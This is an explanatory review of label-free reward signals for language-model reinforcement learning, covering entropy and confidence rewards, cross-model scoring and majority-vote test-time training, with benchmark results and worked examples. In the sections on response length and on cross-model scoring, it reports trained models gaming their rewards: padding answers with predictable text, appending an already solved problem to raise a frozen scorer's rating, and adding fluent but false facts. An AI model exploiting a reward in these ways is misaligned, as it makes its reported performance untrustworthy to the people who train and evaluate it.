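# Unsupervised Reward Signals for Language Models: Results on Reasoning and on Values

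## What is an unsupervised reward signal?

An unsupervised reward signal is a score for training an AI model, computed without labelled answers or human judgments of the model's output. For language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the score often comes from the model itself. It may measure how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next token are, or how often its separate attempts at a problem agree. Researchers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones.

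Unsupervised reward signals are attractive because they don't require labels. Labels are expensive, and reliable ones become hard to get once a model reaches expert level in a field (He, Zuo et al., 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). In 2025, several groups tried to do without labels. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) reports that using the model's own confidence as the only reward raised scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang et al., 2025) reports similar gains in mathematics and coding, but no improvement when the task was to predict a particular person's values.

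### How a reward changes a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, which researchers call the policy. A sample, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete response drawn from the policy.

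A training step draws several samples for the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights so that the better-scored samples become likelier and the worse-scored ones less likely. Most of the work on unsupervised rewards does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each sample with its own group:

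advantage of a sample = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right sample gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then pushes the log-probability of right samples up and that of wrong samples down, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic version, every token in a sample has the same advantage, so any mistakes in a sample that reaches the right answer are reinforced too.

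Only differences in reward within the group affect the update. If all eight samples get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group adds nothing to the update, however many of its samples were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 give two samples advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.49.

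Any reward is an imperfect guide, and a policy that chases it far enough will find places where it misleads. The usual precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the current policy's probability for the response divided by the starting model's. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question.

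### Where the reward comes from

The loop works the same way regardless of who or what supplies the reward. The most trustworthy source is a program that checks the model's work against a known solution in mathematics or a set of tests in coding. The scoring is automatic and easy, but producing the solutions and tests is neither. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task still needs its own answer or test, and that many tasks, such as creative writing, have no single right answer.

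For those tasks developers usually turn to a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses from preference data, meaning human judgments of which response is better. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the standard example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model r then learns to make this quantity small, on average over the pairs:

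−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the higher-scoring response. Once trained, the reward model can score new responses without further human judgments. Its scores only approximate human preferences, and OpenAI added the drift penalty to keep the policy from exploiting differences between the two.

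The remaining source of reward is the model itself. He et al. call a reward intrinsic when the model alone generates it, and divide such rewards into two groups. Certainty-based rewards are higher when the model's probabilities are more concentrated. Ensemble-based rewards are higher when a sample agrees with the other samples, in the simplest case when its final answer is the most common one. A third group, which they do not include, uses the geometry of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally to produce each token.

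A reward can also come from outside the model without using human labels. He and colleagues describe two such sources. One is ordinary unlabelled text, where the model reasons about the hidden next word of a document and is rewarded for predicting it correctly. The other is any task where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. Proof assistants such as Lean similarly check mathematical proofs. The main argument for these checks is that they stay equally strict however capable the model becomes. But people still wrote the tests and chose what counts as success, and Yang and colleagues note that a proof assistant can accept a proof of a theorem that someone translated wrongly into its formal language.

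The line between intrinsic and external rewards is not always clear. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) scores a response by the probability that a second language model assigns to it. This reward is external in that it comes from outside the policy. But the second model may share the policy's mistakes, which a compiler will not, so the reward has less of the independence that makes external rewards appealing.

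### Entropy

The simplest intrinsic reward uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of about 0.80 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 the total is about 0.39. An even split would give 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, and complete certainty would give 0.

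The formula does not depend on which token is right. If the third token is right, the second distribution is worse than the first even though it has half the entropy, because it gives that token a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

Entropy is easily confused with surprisal, which uses only the probability of the token drawn. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, drawing the first has a surprisal of 0.36 and drawing the third has a surprisal of 2.30. Entropy is the average surprisal over many draws, so it is 0.80 whichever token is drawn. Papers build rewards from both quantities, but Yang and colleagues warn against reading either as a probability of being correct.

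Prabhudesai and colleagues turn entropy into a reward by averaging it over the tokens of a response and negating the result. If two samples have average entropies of 0.39 and 0.80, their rewards are −0.39 and −0.80, and their advantages are +1 and −1. One right and one wrong answer would get the same advantages from a checker, and the rest of the algorithm runs unchanged.

When every sample in a group is wrong, a checker gives them all 0 and the group does not affect the update. The entropy reward still makes the most confident wrong answer more likely, because the samples' entropies will almost certainly differ.

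The drift penalty does little to prevent this at the strengths some researchers use. Moving from the first toy distribution to the second lowers entropy by 0.41 nats and produces a KL divergence of about 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty for that move roughly 0.0001. They chose a small coefficient so that the penalty would not interfere with minimizing entropy.

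### Before language models

The idea dates back to at least 2004, when *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio) considered a classifier with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and added a training term that favoured confident predictions on the unlabelled ones. The paper states that, on their own, "unlabeled data convey no information" about the labels, so the method has to assume a relationship between the two. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated, so that few examples lie near a good boundary and the classifier is rarely unsure about them.

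On artificial data, the method cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier trained with every label. The unlabelled examples helped mostly when the classes overlapped little, as the assumption would suggest. When the labels had nothing to do with how the data clustered, the method's accuracy did not suffer, because cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out labelled examples) set the weight of the entropy term close to zero. The labels therefore served both to train the classifier and to detect when confidence was worthless. A language model that trains on entropy alone has no labels for either purpose. In practice, a validation set can partly restore the second check, and Agarwal and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training.

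Later work removed labels from the adaptation step. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts to a new kind of data while in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapted image classifiers by minimizing the entropy of their predictions, changing under 1% of the parameters. On a benchmark of corrupted photographs, this reduced error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only recomputed the network's normalization statistics. But adapting a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The classifier was wrong on most of the new images before it adapted, so it plausibly had few confident, correct predictions to reinforce.

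Wang and colleagues had reason to expect their method to work, because predictions with lower entropy are more often right. This may not fully explain the method's success, even on images. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes experiments that left out selected images, some chosen by their initial entropy, and concludes that accuracy and entropy on individual images may matter less to that success than people had thought.

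Reinforcement learning researchers had long rewarded high entropy to keep an agent trying new things, and "intrinsic reward" usually meant a bonus for novelty. The newer methods for language models instead reward a model for becoming more confident. Like the older classifiers, they rely on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is more confident. Later sections use "confidence-correctness alignment" to mean the degree to which this assumption holds.

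### Three things that papers call "values"

The meaning of "right" is clear for a mathematics problem but less clear for values, partly because papers use "alignment" and "human values" to refer to quite different targets.

The target is often a general preference about response quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* counts a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and relies mainly on contractors' ratings to measure this. Pairs of contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. These preferences generalize fairly well to new people. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose ratings they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. Such ratings mostly capture whether a response does what the user asked, which has little to do with ethics.

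Other papers mean shared moral judgments that most people accept, such as that needless cruelty is wrong. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether models understand these judgments. When annotators in India relabelled its everyday moral scenarios, their majority verdict matched the American labels 93.9% of the time. Agreement between two individuals would be lower, since this figure compares majorities. The high agreement is also partly due to the choice of scenarios, which *DailyDilemmas* (2024) describes as clear-cut. That paper collects 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which values conflict.

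The third target is individual values, meaning the views a particular person or group holds on questions where reasonable people differ. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned answers to the World Values Survey into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads some of one respondent's statements and predicts which others that person would choose. The right answer is the one the respondent gave, so it changes from person to person, and a model that is confident about what people in general believe can still be wrong about a particular respondent. Agarwal and colleagues found no gain on this task, but their result is not direct evidence about the other two targets.

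There is less evidence on values than on reasoning, partly because most of this research has not studied values. He et al., for instance, restrict their definition of the field to tasks with verifiable answers.

An intrinsic reward adds no facts, so any improvement must draw on something the model already had. Agarwal and colleagues think that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, gives models abilities they do not reliably use, and that rewarding confidence brings these out. According to Yang and colleagues, this requires that the model already give good answers a useful share of its probability and that its confidence correlate with correctness on the task. These conditions are still disputed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) calls the question of when label-free training works unsettled and offers a different kind of explanation. This leaves open why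 a signal with no outside information helps at all, and whether what makes it work for mathematics also holds for preferences about responses, shared moral judgments, or one person's values.

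## How do entropy and confidence rewards improve reasoning?

A confidence reward helps only if a model's more confident attempts at a problem are more often right. Researchers measure confidence with different formulas, and the choice affects which responses training reinforces.

### Four measures of confidence

Write p_t for the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, y_t for the token drawn there, T for the number of tokens in the response, and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Most of the results below come from four rewards:

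- token entropy: −Σ H(p_t), summed over positions
- sequence log-probability: Σ ln p_t(y_t), which equals ln p(y) for the whole response y
- self-certainty: (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t), where U gives every token the probability 1/V
- sequence probability: p(y), the product of all the p_t(y_t)

Agarwal and colleagues tested rewards based on token entropy and sequence log-probability. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used token entropy, but averaged it over the tokens in the response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained on self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, and Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) trained on sequence probability in *Confidence Is All You Need*.

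Averaged over many responses drawn from the model, the token-entropy and sequence log-probability rewards both equal minus the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. They can differ a good deal on a single response, because log-probability depends on the sampled tokens, while entropy depends on all the possible tokens at each step. Agarwal and colleagues suggest log-probability for short problems, where keeping a few lines of reasoning open does no harm, and token entropy for long ones, where uncertainty at every step can lead the reasoning astray.

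Self-certainty and entropy can rank distributions in opposite orders. At one position, self-certainty is −(1/V) Σ ln(V · p(v)), so every token in the vocabulary counts equally, whereas entropy weights each token by its probability. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 and a self-certainty of 0.93. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001 have a higher entropy, 0.51, which indicates less confidence. They also have a higher self-certainty, 1.82, which indicates more confidence, because the third token is almost impossible. A Qwen2.5 model has about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, nearly all of them implausible at any given point, and self-certainty mostly reflects how low their probabilities are.

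Li and colleagues arrived at sequence probability by considering majority voting, which they concluded picks out the peak of a distribution. The average of p(y) over the model's own samples is Σ p(y)², the chance that two independent samples are identical word for word. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same response. Sequence probability and its logarithm rank responses the same way, but raw probabilities vary so much that the most likely sample in a group can easily outweigh all the others combined.

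### Long and short responses

Reasoning takes many tokens, so it matters how a reward depends on length. If the reward is the sum of token log-probabilities or the product of token probabilities, every extra token lowers it. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of −10.5. For 200 such tokens, the log-probability is −21.1, and the probability is about 38,000 times smaller.

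Dividing by T removes this penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding its answer with predictable text. If the model follows its 100 tokens with 100 more at probability 0.99 each, the total log-probability falls to −11.5, but the average rises from −0.105 to −0.058.

Zhao and colleagues observed both effects. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for total log-probability, its responses shrank rapidly and its accuracy dropped. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for average log-probability, its responses grew too long and training became unstable. Yet Agarwal and colleagues got good results from total log-probability. They started from a larger model that already specialized in mathematics, and they used a much lower learning rate (one thirtieth of Zhao's, by the two papers' figures). This reward may therefore be safe only if training changes the model slightly.

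Self-certainty is also an average, and its formula doesn't rule out padding. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found it less biased towards long text than entropy-based measures. But when they scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer.

### Training on entropy alone

Agarwal and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts. The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The coding runs started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a version of the same model further trained on worked reasoning.

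Two training methods lowered entropy. In direct fine-tuning, the model writes one response per prompt, and the update makes its next-token distribution more peaked at each position in that response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes four responses per prompt, and the update makes the responses it was more confident in more likely.

Direct fine-tuning and the token-entropy reward are closely related, because each follows one of the two parts that sum to the gradient of the policy's entropy. Direct fine-tuning lowers entropy by making the model more confident about the next token at the points it reaches. The token-entropy reward lowers it by steering the model towards text where it was already confident. The log-probability reward follows both parts on average.

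For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also trained the same models on labelled data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each sample with the average of the others in its group. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning (labels) | GRPO (labels) | RLOO (labels) | Entropy fine-tuning | Log-probability reward | Token-entropy reward |
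|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| AMC | 31.3 | 30.2 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| AIME | 15.6 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 14.4 | 21.1 | 18.9 |
| Minerva | 14.7 | 17.6 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Olympiad | 19.0 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| Math average | 24.9 | 25.7 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| LeetCode | 26.1 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
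| LiveCodeBench | 18.4 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Coding average | 22.3 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |

In both subjects, the token-entropy reward scored between the two reinforcement learning methods that used labels. Entropy fine-tuning scored nearly as well in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation.

The averages give equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. AIME, a hard American high-school contest, contributes only 90 problems. The token-entropy reward solved three more of them than the starting model, RLOO solved seven more, and entropy fine-tuning solved one fewer. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but it remains possible that labels help most on the hardest problems.

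Coding performance improved less, and entropy fine-tuning barely helped it. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, which may not resemble the model's pretraining text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the token-entropy reward added six points on the same benchmark after training on the same prompts.

### Lowering entropy without training

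Agarwal and colleagues also tried lowering entropy while the model was answering, without changing its weights. At each step, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. Their method adjusts the logits 5 to 15 times to reduce the entropy, stopping if it reaches a set minimum so that some randomness remains, and then draws a token as usual.

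The method never changes which token is most likely, so it would have no effect on a model that always picks its most likely token. When the model is very unsure, the method can also reorder the lower-ranked tokens, which lowering the sampling temperature, the usual setting for making a model less random, cannot do.

The gains were modest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's mathematics average rose from 44.2% to 46.4%, while always picking the most likely token gave 45.1%. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 40.5% to 42.0%, but an adaptive temperature raised it to 43.3%.

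The most striking claim is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on SciCode, a set of research programming tasks, rose from 4.6% to 10.7%, passing the 9.2% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. SciCode has 65 main problems, so the model went from solving three to solving seven, while GPT-4o solved six. GPT-4o still did much better on the smaller steps that make up those problems, solving 35.4% of them compared with Qwen's 27.1%.

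### Labels that decide when to stop

None of these rewards used labels, but Agarwal and colleagues used labels to decide when to stop training. They stopped every run according to its accuracy on a validation set with known answers, after 40 steps for entropy fine-tuning and 100 for reinforcement learning.

Entropy can keep falling after accuracy has peaked, so the reward alone doesn't show when accuracy starts to drop. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on an entropy reward for two epochs (passes through the data), accuracy first rose about as high as it did with self-certainty, then declined steadily while the reward kept improving.

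The result can reasonably be called almost label-free, because the only labels it needs are in the validation set used for early stopping, which can be far smaller than the 60,000 labelled prompts that GRPO and RLOO needed. Those methods also used early stopping, so the comparison is fair. But the people most interested in these rewards want to use them where nobody can check the answers, so they wouldn't have a validation set. They could fix the number of training steps in advance, but they would have to base that number on experience with labelled tasks and hope that it carries over.

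### Practising on the test questions

Prabhudesai and colleagues used their method, RENT, to train four Qwen models and one Mistral model, with a separate copy of each model for each of five benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. This is a legitimate form of test-time adaptation, but it measures improvement on questions the model has practised, which is easier to achieve than improvement on new ones.

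Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, from 42.3% to 50.1% on AMC, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, its score rose from 31.1% to 36.5%.

The exception is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with separate training and test questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little room to improve there and went from 90.6% to 91.1%. The Mistral model went from 38.1% to 49.2%, which is the best evidence in the paper that the effect carries over to new questions.

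Some or all of the improvement could come from models learning to give their answers in a format the marking software can read. To test this, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models on a reward for correct formatting alone. The entropy reward did better in 22 of 25 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. The format reward took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to 15.6% on AIME, so most of the entropy reward's gain there came from something else. Formatting accounts for most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GPQA, where the entropy reward raised the score from 22.5% to 40.0% and the format reward raised it to 34.0%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, which also points to a formatting problem.

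### Self-certainty and transfer to code

Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, sampling seven responses to each. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500. GRPO with rewards based on the correct answers did slightly better, at 82.6% and 63.6%.

Neither training run included code, yet the model trained on self-certainty rose from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, while the one trained with GRPO fell to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their reward teaches habits that transfer because it covers the whole response rather than just the final answer.

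Other experiments in the paper make this advantage look fragile. It disappeared in larger models. On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty scored 19.0% and GRPO 20.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, while with Qwen2.5-14B self-certainty scored 30.0% and GRPO 29.6%. The advantage also depended on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The 3B model scored 15.3% with β at 0.005, but only 8.1% with no penalty, which was lower than before training. Mathematics scores hardly changed with β, so finding the right setting for code required testing on code.

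The 3B model's gains in mathematics from self-certainty came almost immediately. After only ten training steps, it had reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its scores at the end of training.

The method also worked outside the Qwen family. On the MATH benchmark, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for GRPO. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a model whose training data is public, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO.

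When labels exist, self-certainty may be most useful as a warm-up. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH500 after one epoch of self-certainty training followed by one of GRPO, compared with 64.4% after two epochs of GRPO. Averaging the two signals at every step did not help.

### Twenty steps of training

Li and colleagues reported large gains after only 10 or 20 training steps on the AIME 2024 questions, with 16 samples per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500, from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva, and from 15.1% to 35.9% on OlympiadBench. On AIME 2024 itself, it rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or from four problems to eight. The 1.5B version gained 26.8 points on MATH500 but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA.

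Much of this gain probably reflects a poor starting point. Li and colleagues say that the untrained model often failed to function properly under their evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues tested the same untrained model on MATH500 and got 43.8%, 7.6 points lower than Li and colleagues' score. Since the test procedure can move the baseline that far, some of the gain likely comes from the model learning to cope with the procedure.

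It is also unclear how much sequence probability contributed to the results. The basic method weights each sample by p(y), but Li and colleagues found that adding a small constant to every weight, such as 0.1, improved the results, and their pseudocode includes it. A response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a p(y) of about two in ten million. That is negligible next to 0.1, so all 16 samples would count almost equally, however confident the model was in each. The method would come close to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own output.

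### Are confident answers more often right?

All of these methods work only if confidence and correctness are correlated within each problem, because GRPO and RLOO compare a sample only with other samples for the same prompt. If a model is confident and right on every attempt at the easy problems, and unconfident and wrong on every attempt at the hard ones, confidence predicts correctness perfectly over the whole set. But the attempts at any one problem are either all right or all wrong, so a confidence reward can't favor right answers over wrong ones.

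Zhao and colleagues used a rank-based statistical test to compare the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH500. The separation was clearest in the model trained on self-certainty, which is encouraging because such training could have made the model equally sure of everything. But the comparison pools answers to different problems, so part of the gap may exist just because easy problems produce answers that are both confident and correct.

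Prabhudesai and colleagues show that accuracy and confidence rise together during training on AMC and MATH500. This is weak evidence, because the reward is designed to raise confidence, which would therefore correlate with anything else that rose during training.

In measurements made before any training, the model's confidence towards the end of a response correlated with accuracy much better than its confidence at the beginning. But confidence in the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor of accuracy. This is probably because the answer follows almost automatically once the reasoning is written down, so the model states it confidently whether or not the reasoning is sound.

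For code, the main evidence that a model's confidence is related to whether its programs work comes from benchmark gains. The token-entropy reward raised the coding average by nearly five points, which would be hard to explain if the two were unrelated. But this gain doesn't measure how strong the relationship is, or whether it holds among attempts at the same problem. Gains also depend on the model. Agarwal and colleagues got much less from the same training in mathematics with a Llama model, and they suspect that its confidence was less reliable to begin with.

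### Scoring with a second model

When a model is confidently wrong, its own probabilities don't reveal the mistake, but a model with different training might assign the wrong tokens a low probability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares a model's own entropy with signals from a second model that reads its answers. It describes the second model's surprise as most informative when the first model is confidently wrong.

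*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* turns that surprise into a reward. In its simplest form, the reward is the average log-probability that a second model q gives to the tokens of the response:

reward = (1/T) Σ ln q(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

For the total rather than the average, the expected reward splits into two familiar quantities:

expected reward = −(entropy of the policy) − KL(policy ‖ second model)

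Training therefore lowers the policy's entropy, as the other confidence rewards do, and also pulls the policy towards the second model. The paper describes a drift penalty as limiting this pull, but the penalty is zero in its listed settings.

The experiments used small models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and 5,000 prompts for open-ended chat. Two larger language models judged the results. After training, Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons with its untrained version, counting ties as half, compared with 58.0% when it was trained with RENT.

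A separate experiment varied the second model. The win rate was 70.0% with the strongest second model, 63.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B scored its own responses, and 55.8% when the second model had random weights, where 50% would mean no change. Using an independent model therefore added about seven points over self-scoring, out of a total gain of twenty. An OLMo model trained this way won 44.0% of comparisons with a version trained on preference comparisons, which the paper calls a match, though it is a narrow loss.

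The tests did not cover mathematics or code, so they do not show that a second model improves reasoning. One result illustrates how the reward can fail. Before training, a Qwen model answered only "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. After training, it gave the same answer but falsely added that Canberra was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. A reward for unsurprising text does little to discourage these errors because they read like ordinary encyclopedia prose.

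## How does majority voting work as a reward?

A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and the attempts that end in the most common answer receive the reward, regardless of how confident their reasoning was.

Majority voting began as a way to choose an answer without any training. In self-consistency, a method from 2022, a model samples many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues explain the intuition in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026). Correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

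### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The most common answer becomes a provisional label.
4. Half of the responses go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model.

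The label lasts only until the question comes up again. A new vote among the updated model's answers then replaces it, so the labels can improve as the model does.

Like Prabhudesai and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, without the answers, and used a separate copy of the model for each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after training.

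| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
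| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Every model improved in mathematics, most of them by a lot. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as quickly from its own votes as from the true answers to the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on AMC, ended more than 20 points above the score the untrained model got by voting over 16 samples, which it couldn't have done if it had only learned to imitate its original majority answers.

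Some of the improvement probably came from models learning to finish their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they were finished. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them and used 624 tokens on average. The gain shrank as the problems got harder, from 45 points at the easiest level to 17 at the hardest.

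This explanation can't be complete, because voting also helped models that developers had already trained heavily to reason. Qwen3-8B, in its "thinking" mode with a limit of 32,768 tokens, rose from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME 2024.

### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10, and eight samples end in 10, 10, 10, 10, 7, 7, 3 and 5. The most common answer, 10, becomes the label. Four samples get a reward of 1 and four get 0, the same rewards a checker with the answer key would give. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1.

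Suppose the right answer is still 10, but the samples end in 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 2, 4 and 8. The most common answer is 7, so the label is wrong. The two samples that answered 7 get a reward of 1 when they should get 0. The other six get 0, which is correct because their answers are also wrong. Six of the eight rewards are therefore correct even though the label is not.

Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit", and it depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If the samples had been 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 and 5, the label would be the same but only two of the eight rewards would be correct. In general, when the label is wrong,

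share of correct rewards = 1 − share of samples giving the label − share giving the true answer

Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy of majority-vote labels and the resulting rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most common answer made up just 16.6% of its predictions, so even when that answer was wrong, few samples could be rewarded for it.

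The 92% is only about five points higher than the accuracy of giving every sample a reward of 0. The untrained model answers about 13% of these questions correctly, so a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, but it would teach the model nothing if every sample received it. Zuo and colleagues find that weaker models can get more accurate rewards, because most of their answers are wrong and 0 is the correct reward for them.

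The update reinforces only a wrong answer, even though six of the eight rewards are correct. A checker would give all eight samples 0, and the group would have no effect. The vote gives each sample that answered 7 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If one of the other six had ended in 10, the correct answer, it would have got −0.58 as well. Scattered errors limit how many samples a bad label rewards, but they don't move the model towards the right answer.

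The gains must therefore come largely from elsewhere, and one obvious source is questions where the majority answer is right. Training on a question may also improve the model's general habits even when the label is wrong. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on 32 problems where the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. Lucky hits can't explain much of that result, because the errors were concentrated on one answer.

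The GPQA results fit the scattered-errors argument better. Each question has four options, so wrong answers can spread over only three, and the gains were small. But GPQA also requires specialist knowledge, which voting can't supply, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two explains the small gains.

### More samples help only sometimes

A vote can go wrong by chance or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. The wrong answer wins the vote about 27% of the time with nine samples and about 5% of the time with 65. If the percentages are reversed, extra samples make the wrong answer almost certain to win.

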